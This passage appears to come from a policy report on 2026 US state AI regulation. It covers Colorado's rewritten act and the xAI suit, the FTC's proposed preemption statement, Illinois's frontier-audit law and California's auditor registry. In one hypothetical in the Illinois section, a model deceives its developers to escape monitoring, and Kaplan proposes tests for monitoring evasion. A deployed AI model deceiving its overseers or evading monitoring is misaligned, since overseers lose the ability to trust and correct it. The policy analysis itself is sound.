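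The exemption looks like the more vulnerable part of the act. The argument about unintended disparities would be hard to limit to Colorado, because federal employment law has long prohibited some practices with an unjustified disparate impact, whether or not the employer intended it.

This was the task force's kind of case, but the department did not need the executive order to join it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance, and the judge granted the department's motion on that basis the same day. The department did not make the interstate commerce or preemption arguments that the order recommends. An equal protection argument would be of little use against the frontier laws, which do not require companies to compare results across racial or other groups.

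On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between the parties to pause the case. Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. This restriction also covers any law that replaces the act, and it is not limited to xAI. As worded, it would prevent the attorney general from ever penalising a company for a violation during that period, even if the state eventually wins. xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

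Weiser had agreed to the pause, and the judge made no finding on whether the act was constitutional, though McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes the pause as a federal court blocking the law. The agreement spared Colorado the cost of defending a law that its legislature was about to rewrite.

### What Colorado gave up

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and its main requirements begin on January 1, 2027. The lawsuits probably sped up the rewrite, but they did not start it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis had released draft language the month before the court's order, when the debate was about whether developers or deployers should be liable for discriminatory outcomes. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* (2026) attributes the repeal to concern about compliance costs.

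Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes which parts of Colorado's 2024 act no longer apply. Companies have no duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers don't need a risk management program or a yearly impact assessment, and nobody has to report to the attorney general within 90 days. The 2024 act also gave companies a defense if they followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed violations through testing or feedback. Companies have lost that defense and the incentive to test that it provided.

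The remaining provisions mainly concern disclosure and individual decisions. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, and its limitations. Deployers must notify people when a system will materially influence an important decision about them, and must explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. The person can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a trained human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Companies must keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but the law also specifies how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits under other state laws.

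Suppose an employer's screening software rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. The 2024 act would have required the employer to assess the software every year and take reasonable care to prevent such a pattern. Under the replacement, each rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and a review, but nobody has to look at the applicants as a group, and one applicant is unlikely to detect the pattern from a single rejection. EPIC said that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", which seems fair. Companies would have done the yearly assessments themselves, but a regulator or outside auditor could have examined the records.

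### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The executive order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 11 to explain when federal consumer protection law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to publish a proposed statement and invited comments until July 31.

The FTC's argument starts from the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC assumes that people generally use AI systems to get accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may deceive them. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that the steering can still be deceptive if the company does it to comply with a state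 law, and gives Colorado's revised act as an example. It concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

The FTC weakens this argument when it accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by being truthful about the aims of its model. If so, the company could comply with both governments by obeying Colorado's law and telling its users how it does so. The FTC could then no longer argue for conflict preemption on the ground that obeying both laws is impossible. It would have to show that the state law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act, which bans deception but does not set a standard for the accuracy of AI models.

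Colorado's law is also a poor example since it was rewritten. The 2024 act arguably put pressure on companies to adjust their systems' results, but its replacement mainly requires notices, explanations and human review, none of which changes what a model produces. Requirements to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor do not change it either, so the theory would barely affect the frontier laws even if courts accepted it.

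Besides disputing the FTC's authority, EPIC (2026) argued that the agency had not shown how complying with a state law deceives anyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on free-speech grounds in a joint comment with other organisations. EFF (2026) argued that the statement would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the statement's vagueness would help officials pressure companies informally. According to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*, AI systems often give different answers to the same question, and the FTC has no test for telling an honest error from deliberate steering.

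In late November the statement was still a proposal. Even a final version would not bind a court, but it could influence companies because the FTC can investigate and sue them under Section 5. A company might decide that following a state law too closely is the greater legal risk.

### No ruling on the administration's arguments

As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether any of the administration's arguments defeats a state AI law. In Colorado, the April 27 order limits enforcement but leaves the statute in place (Legal 500, *Automated Decisions*, 2026).

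A federal judge in Minnesota has ruled on a different kind of AI law, the state's ban on AI tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images. The ban carries penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued three days before it took effect on August 1, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. On September 4 the judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continues. xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it faced irreparable harm, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. The judge also found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The ruling is some evidence that judges will hesitate to suspend a popular state law at the last minute. It is a weak guide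 to the frontier laws, which address less immediate harms and did not come up in the case.

The next decision may come from Colorado. The state adopted its final rules in the second half of November, which gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The firm cautions that xAI may not file. If it does, it will probably have to amend its complaint first, because Colorado has repealed the duty that the complaint mainly attacks.

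## May to July 2026: Illinois requires yearly outside audits

A few months after a White House memo helped defeat Utah's transparency bill, Illinois legislators passed a stricter one with votes from both parties. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes most of its duties from the California and New York laws and adds the yearly outside audit that legislators in both states had dropped.

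### Eight weeks from first draft to signature

SB 315 began as one of the nearly empty bills that Illinois leaders often file for members to fill in later. The Senate president filed it in January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech". On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, replaced its text with an AI safety act. The Senate passed a revised version 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers signed on as sponsors.

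The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had introduced a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which provided for outside audits of large frontier developers and also covered large chatbot providers and child protection. SB 315 kept the audits but not the chatbot provisions.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6. He said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, for which governments had built safeguards instead of banning the technology or leaving it alone.

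The audit clause changed in May. Edly-Allen's first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have started the audits in January 2027 and included almost no rules on who could do them. Eight days later she filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which postponed the audits by a year and added rules on auditors' independence and competence. It also gave companies more control over what auditors could take away and what officials could read. Nearly all of that version became law.

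### When each duty begins

Law firms disagree about the start date. Cooley gives January 1, 2028 for the whole act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a Skadden client memo, gives January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later. The enacted text supports Skadden's dates.

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts. The company must also pay a share of the state's cost of running the law. The requirements for transparency reports and incident reports start the same day, as do the whistleblower protections. Only the safety framework and audit requirements start later, on January 1, 2028. A company that assumed the later date applied to everything could owe $1,000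 for each day it operated without a disclosure statement.

A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 2028 begins has 90 days before it must hire an auditor. Suppose a company had $900 million in revenue in 2027 and, on March 1, 2028, starts training a model that will take 2 × 10^26 operations. It first qualifies that day because it exceeds both thresholds, $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year and 10^26 operations. Its audit duty starts 90 days later, on May 30, but it needs a framework from March 1 because that requirement has no grace period.

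The act requires the company to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If our example company received its first report on September 30, it would have to publish the report by October 30. A slow audit could delay publication into 2029.

### What the auditor checks

Section 10(d) requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. That section contains the duties to write, publish, follow and review the framework, the requirements for transparency reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use, the ban on false statements, and the rules on redaction. The duties to report incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers and file a disclosure statement are in other sections.

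Several law firms miss this limit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Cooley both describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) correctly confines the audit to the section on frameworks. The difference could matter if a company hid a serious incident from the state, because the act does not directly require the auditor to look for that. The auditor might still find it, since every framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

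The company decides what to promise in its framework, within the same ten subjects as in California. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The auditor would check that the company ran the tests it described, and that any model that reached the threshold had the safeguards before release. If the company set the threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, the auditor could still report full compliance. The auditor must recommend improvements, but only to the company's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". The act does not require anyone to assess whether the framework is good enough.

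The ban on false statements brings the auditor closest to judging how dangerous a model is. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If a company claims that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor would have to compare that claim with the company's own test results. This could expose a company that concealed a bad result, but not one whose tests were too weak to find the problem, because the auditor does not have to run new tests and the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

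The auditor must judge compliance, explain the reasons for any material deviation, and assess whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they had, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

The first draft asked for "any identified instances of noncompliance", but the final wording lets an auditor leave out small failures. Financial auditors also ignore trivial errors, but they have had decades to work out what counts as material. An AI auditor will have to decide, with no precedent, whether a company that ran a promised test two weeks late has deviated materially. DLA Piper points out that the act also does not define "internal controls". Latham & Watkins suggest that they could include a chief AI safety officer,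 board oversight of catastrophic risk, and written procedures for escalating incidents.

### Who may audit, and on what terms

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, that phrase normally refers to the professional rules for auditing financial statements. AI safety has no equivalent rules, and the Illinois legislature did not ask any agency to write them. Nobody licenses the auditors or approves a company's choice of auditor.

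The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects this to reduce the number of candidates considerably at first. Accounting and compliance firms may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Latham & Watkins suggests that cybersecurity auditors might be able to learn the subject by 2028.

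The ban on financial interests plainly covers shares but may not cover a large consulting contract, because the act does not define "financial interest" and lets the developer pay the auditor "for its services". Congress restricted such contracts for financial auditors after Enron, and a similar rule would have removed the doubt. The developer can also replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

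The May 19 amendment added permission for developers to keep auditors on site and restrict their notes. The first draft gave auditors unredacted materials "as necessary". Auditors of US public companies must keep their working papers for seven years so that inspectors can check the work. Illinois, by contrast, lets a developer prevent its auditor from keeping any materials. An auditor later accused of carelessness might have little evidence to defend its work except the report.

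The act also has no procedure for disputes over access. If a company withholds the minutes of a safety meeting, claiming they are not "reasonably necessary", the auditor can say so in its report or withdraw from the audit.

### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The redaction rules follow California's, but the developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

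State officials also get the redacted copy. The enacted text says they may have access to the report "with redactions, upon request", and DLA Piper concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The bill's first draft would have let officials see the report with only the redactions that federal law required. Cooley's summary says companies send officials the audit report and does not mention redactions.

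This is probably the most damaging of the May changes. The attorney general is the only official who can sue for most violations, and will depend on a copy that the potential defendant has redacted. A company could redact a security failure in good faith, because describing it might help hackers, and the attorney general might then never learn that the company had broken its framework. The description of the redaction may hint at the failure, and in a lawsuit the attorney general could ask the court for the full report. The act exempts any copies that officials hold from the state's public records law, which suggests the drafters expected officials to receive full copies sometimes.

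Even so, the public will learn more under the Illinois law than it would have under the audit clause that California removed from SB 53. Anyone will be able to read a report on a named company, whereas the California clause would have made only anonymised findings public.

Fast drafting left at least one mistake. The public records exemption is also meant to cover employees' reports of wrongdoing, but it cites section 30, which concerns other legal duties, instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court would probably read the citation as section 20.

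### Penalties for developers and none for auditors

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Members of the public cannot sue under the act. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although the act also gives them duties.

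An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, and the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a report that describes a broken promise could help the attorney general prove a violation, which gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Cooley warns that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators".

The act sets no penalty for the auditor, unlike SB 1047 and the clause removed from SB 53. An auditor in Illinois who signs a careless report could still face a claim under ordinary contract or fraud law. But the developer is the obvious party to bring a contract claim, and it has little reason to sue over an overly favorable report.

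Whistleblowers may provide some check on auditors. The act amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to stop employers from retaliating against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. The amendment is not limited to AI companies, so it appears to protect an audit firm's staff from retaliation by the firm. The developer's confidentiality terms might still discourage them from speaking.

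The fines are small relative to company revenue. For the company in the example above, with annual revenue of $900 million, the maximum is 0.11 percent of revenue for a first violation and 0.33 percent for a later one. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum for a later violation is 0.6 percent.

Most frontier developers are far larger than that. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, it would take more than 200 repeat violations, each fined the maximum $3 million, to cost Anthropic 1 percent of a year's revenue. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a company could save money by skipping its first one. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

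### When a federal rule can replace the state's

Under section 17, a developer may comply with a federal rule instead of the Illinois act if the state agency has designated that rule as equivalent. The rule must require incident reporting at least roughly as strict as that in Illinois, though the reports need not go to Illinois. It must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act's. It must also require independent outside audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

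A developer that chooses this route declares to the agency that it intends to do so. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state act to the extent that it meets the federal rule, and treats a failure to meet the federal rule as a violation of the state act.

The first draft let a federal rule replace only the incident reporting duties, as in California. The May 19 amendment let a federal rule replace the whole act, but only if the rule required audits. Without that condition, a federal incident reporting rule could have ended the Illinois audits within months of their start.

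The federal audits must cover the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and its "critical safety incident reporting", but the Illinois audit does not directly cover incident reporting to the state. A federal audit modelled exactly on section 10(d) might therefore fail the test, depending on how strictly the agency reads the requirement.

No federal law yet requires AI developers to hire outside auditors. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, and Latham & Watkins think a later federal framework could qualify under section 17 if it also required audits, incident reporting and risk assessments. Agency guidance can count under section 17, but it normally cannot require a company to do anything, so it would be unlikely to meet the audit condition.

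Section 17 applies only where Illinois chooses to defer to a federal rule, so it gives the state no protection against preemption by Congress.

### How the three state laws compare

The three laws share their thresholds and their main publishing duties. They differ mostly in enforcement and in what companies must tell the state.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
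|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
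| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Where California and New York differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter version, as DLA Piper notes. Some summaries of the New York law are out of date. For example, Levi and colleagues report a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and a $100 million minimum for computing costs, which appear to predate the 2026 amendments.

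Latham & Watkins expects a company that already complies with the other two laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach the three laws share, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Audits strengthen that argument, because disclosing safety commitments is of little use unless the company keeps them, which an audit can check.

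### Capable models below the compute threshold

Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, which raises a more basic problem for all three laws. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, added that many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Anthropic probably still has to hire an auditor. "Most" suggests that at least one model was above the threshold, and Illinois counts a model whether or not the company releases it. But the audit would cover much less than it seems to, because the framework only has to apply to the company's frontier models.

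Suppose that in 2028 a company sells an old model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a stronger new one trained with 6 × 10^25. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework for the old model. The company could release the new model without a transparency report, and if that model deceived its developers to escape monitoring, the act would encourage but not require the company to report it. The company might voluntarily apply its framework to both models, but the attorney general probably could not penalise it for breaking a promise about the new one, which the law would not cover.

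The first draft covered anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, while the enacted version covers a person who "trains" one. A developer that trained one large model in 2026 and only smaller ones afterwards could therefore argue that the law no longer covers it.

Illinois counts later training towards the total, so a company cannot stay below the 10^26 threshold by splitting the work into stages. But a stronger model could still fall below the threshold if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train it. The definition also does not clearly count the computing power spent on a large model whose outputs a company uses to train a smaller one.

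Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left one incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules, IT之家 reported. He expects the lower threshold Anthropic recommends, 10^25, to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that would burden them more than most of their competitors.

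David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected on November 30 that a threshold of 10^25 operations could impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But Anthropic's figures show that some leading models take less than a tenth of that. Legislators could also limit the cost to small companies by keeping the $500 million revenue test. However, a lower threshold would also become outdated as algorithms keep improving.

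Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on an index of overall capability and showed how poorly a limit on loss could work. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit on loss would have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies. Illinois legislators will have regular chances to consider such changes, because the emergency management agency must report to them every year and may recommend updates to the act. The first report is due by January 1, 2029, a year after the audits begin.

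## August to September 2026: California sets rules for the auditors

Illinois legislators required audits but let each developer choose its auditor without official review. A consultancy that knows little about AI safety could therefore sell audits, and a company that wanted an easy audit could hire it.

Two California laws are meant to close this gap. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public registry of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026, and cited concerns raised by "recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

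StateScoop also referred to California's "new audit requirements", which is misleading because neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. AB 1405 regulates the auditors that companies choose to hire, and SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to use an IVO.

### Whether standards or audits should come first

Trade groups had argued for more than a year that AI auditing was too immature to regulate or require. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, said in 2025 that the field lacked auditing standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources to do the work. It preferred impact assessments, which companies generally carry out themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed AB 1405 in a letter that demanded legal consequences for auditors' misconduct. They also wanted auditors to have a duty to protect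 clients' secrets, and standards clear enough for shareholders and courts to rely on an audit report.

The description was largely accurate, but it is an odd reason to oppose a bill that would set rules for auditors. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that the field had already begun to grow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire, and firms such as Holistic AI and Babl sell those audits. Professional bodies offer training and certificates. In a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, 91 percent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI.

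This evidence is weaker than it looks. KPMG sells audits, and the New York firms mainly check hiring software for bias, which does little to prepare them to judge whether a company has kept its promises about biological weapons. The committee's better argument was that developers who test their own systems follow no common standard either, and have a reason to be lenient. In the 1980s American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking program that listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president defended the practice, saying it was the reason for building the system.

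Among the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy called its rules "very basic" and a starting point for stronger safeguards. The privacy group Oakland Privacy expected the registry to help companies that had never bought an audit find a qualified auditor. A registry can also help standards form, because auditors must publish how they work and outsiders can compare them. However, AB 1405 leaves the standards themselves to industry. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there are still few for frontier models.

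### SB 813: from legal immunity to a voluntary designation

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March 2025 Sen. McNerney replaced the text with a plan for private regulators of AI. The attorney general would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would set safety standards and certify the AI models and applications that met them. McNerney's office presented the plan as an exchange in which companies that chose to meet the standards would receive certain legal protections.

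Certification would be a complete defense if a certified product injured someone or damaged property, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". The committee's staff pointed out that competing for customers would tempt certifiers to lower their standards, and that the worst penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation. The attorney general could not change a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence.

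Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, told the committee that perhaps a handful of bodies were qualified to become certifiers and that Fathom was one of them. That was a reason for care, because the bill would have given certifiers' approval so much legal force, but it does not make the idea bad.

Supporters, including a group of AI academics, argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency and that legal clarity would encourage companies to take part. Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, replied that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of poor ones.

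McNerney agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had exercised reasonable care. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version of the bill, dated May 1, 2025. According to the legislative tracker Plural Policy, the committee held the bill on May 23, so it went no further that year.

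The January 2026 version dropped the presumption. A new state commission would designate the private bodies, now called IVOs, which could still certify models and withdraw certification. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the plan "lacks clear incentives", according to a Senate floor analysis from that month. The criticism was fair, since the legal protection had been the main reason for a company to volunteer. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

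In June McNerney rewrote the bill again. A seven-member commission would now write the standards itself, in two tiers. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met the minimum requirements of state law, and IVOs would check whether it went well beyond them. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI to do this. It also asked whether the standards would go through the public comment and court review that apply to state regulations.

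TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, because Ohio legislators had proposed their own IVO bill (HB 628) and Connecticut had a pilot program (SB 5). A company certified in one state might face different recognised best practices in another. That burden is real but limited as long as certification is voluntary. A June 2026 House draft would turn IVO status into a federal licence.

By the end of August legislators had removed the commission and the two tiers. On August 30 the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate agreed without a dissenting vote.

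### What IVO status means in the final law

SB 813 as enacted gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must set application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending them. An applicant must describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, material misstatements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

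An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The IVO may not rely on that company for its operations or management. Starting a year or more after its designation, it must send the agency and the legislature annual reports on its methods, its funding and any changes in its governance. It does not have to report what it found at any company.

The law sets a 2028 deadline for the rules but no date for the first designation. It gives IVOs no exclusive rights, and any registered auditor can do the same compliance audits.

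The law is also unclear about what kind of work an IVO does. It defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, but requires it to be an "AI auditor", a term limited to those who do compliance audits. Under another clause, an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. It is therefore debatable whether a laboratory that only tests models for dangerous abilities qualifies, and the agency will have to settle this in its criteria.

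### One injury suit under three versions

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff illustrated the original immunity with a case about self-driving cars. A developer sells certified driving software to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family sues both companies.

Under the March 2025 text, the family would almost certainly recover nothing. The certificate would protect both the developer and the fleet company unless the family proved intentional misconduct, and emails in which managers discussed the danger would not be enough. The staff also noted that companies using a certified product would have a reason not to look for its dangers, because not knowing about a danger would rule out intent.

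Under the May 2025 text, the fleet company would lose its protection because the presumption covered only developers. The emails would be strong evidence that the managers had been careless. The developer would start with a presumption in its favour, which the family could overcome with evidence that the court found contrary to it.

The presumption was a much weaker protection than the complete defense. A family suing for negligence must already produce evidence of carelessness to win, so the presumption would have added little in law. It might still have helped developers in practice by encouraging judges to dismiss weak cases early or families to settle for less. It probably would not have affected strict product liability claims, which do not depend on how careful the maker was, although courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

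Under the law as signed, the family sues both companies under the ordinary rules, with no presumption in anyone's favour. An audit of the software to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the jury a favourable report, and the family can use the same report against it. If the car hit the pedestrian at night and the auditor had written that the developer withheld its night-driving results, the report would hurt the developer's case more than help it.

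The clause mostly confirms what courts could already do, as Consumer Attorneys had argued. It applies to audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter". Earlier versions referred to published standards, but legislators changed the wording when they removed the commission that would have published them. The final law requires the agency to identify existing standards while it develops its criteria for IVOs, but to publish only the criteria and requirements, so lawyers may have to argue over whether a particular standard counts.

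Removing the presumption was probably right while nobody knew how good the certifiers would be, but it leaves companies little reason to hire an IVO. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be incentive enough. That could persuade a start-up selling software to hospitals, but it seems less likely to persuade a leading AI developer, whose customers already buy its models without a certificate.

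### What AB 1405 requires of auditors

AB 1405 has more force because it binds every auditor who does a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, so if the developer hired a firm to check whether it was doing so, the audit would be covered even though no law required the audit. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon would usually not be covered.

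From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Read literally, this might stop a company's own staff from auditing its controls. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, so staff cannot register. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and the agency can clarify it by regulation.

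Registration is easier to obtain than a professional licence, because the law sets no examination or minimum qualification and does not tell the agency to vet applicants. The auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, the laws under which it works, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

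The rules on conduct are stricter. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must turn down a client if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not audit controls it helped design or operate. The people it assigns must together have the necessary expertise. The agency may add professional standards.

The auditor must give the client a report that covers:

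- the scope and results, with the documents needed to support them
- each deficiency and, where appropriate, a way to fix it
- whether the company followed its own safety standards
- anything the auditor could not assess, including gaps in access

A signed and dated statement must confirm that the auditor followed the law's requirements. It covers the auditor's work, not the company's compliance or the safety of its product.

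The requirement that auditors list gaps in their access may be the most useful rule for frontier audits. Illinois gives auditors no procedure for challenging a developer who withholds documents. In California, the auditor must record the gap. The auditor must also keep the evidence behind its conclusions for at least ten years, but it only has to give the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

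Audit firms may not retaliate against employees who report the firm's violations to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or use employment contracts to silence them. TechNet and other trade groups called these protections unnecessary because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and California's Labor Code already protect whistleblowers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Legislators kept the protections, and some overlap with other laws seems acceptable because an audit firm's employee may be the only person outside the client who knows that the team skipped a test.

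Licensed accountants must still register, but the law treats them as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they cover the required subject matter and follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The exemption makes sense on independence, since accountants already answer to a regulator that can take away their licence. But it does little to ensure that an accounting firm understands frontier models, beyond the profession's general duty to be competent.

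### Rules that legislators loosened

Several rules on auditors are weaker in the final bill than in the version Bauer-Kahan took to the Senate in 2025, but the agency has more powers.

| Subject | 2025 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Audits covered | Those that a state statute requires | Any audit of controls needed to comply with state law |
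| Taking a job with the client | Barred for 12 months after the audit | Barred only during the audit |
| Auditing a former employer | Barred for 12 months | Barred for 12 months, but only for people who had a material role in the subject of the audit |
| Financial ties to the client | None except the fee | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Barred |
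| Knowing misstatements in a report | Barred | No specific rule |
| Client's confidential information | Auditor may disclose it only in listed cases | No specific rule |
| Enforcement | Agency passes complaints to other agencies | Agency may also investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case |

The change to the employment rule matters most. An auditor may now start negotiating for a job with a client right after finishing the audit report, and the prospect of that job can make the auditor lenient long before anyone makes an offer. Federal law addresses this risk in financial auditing by barring an accounting firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top finance officers worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

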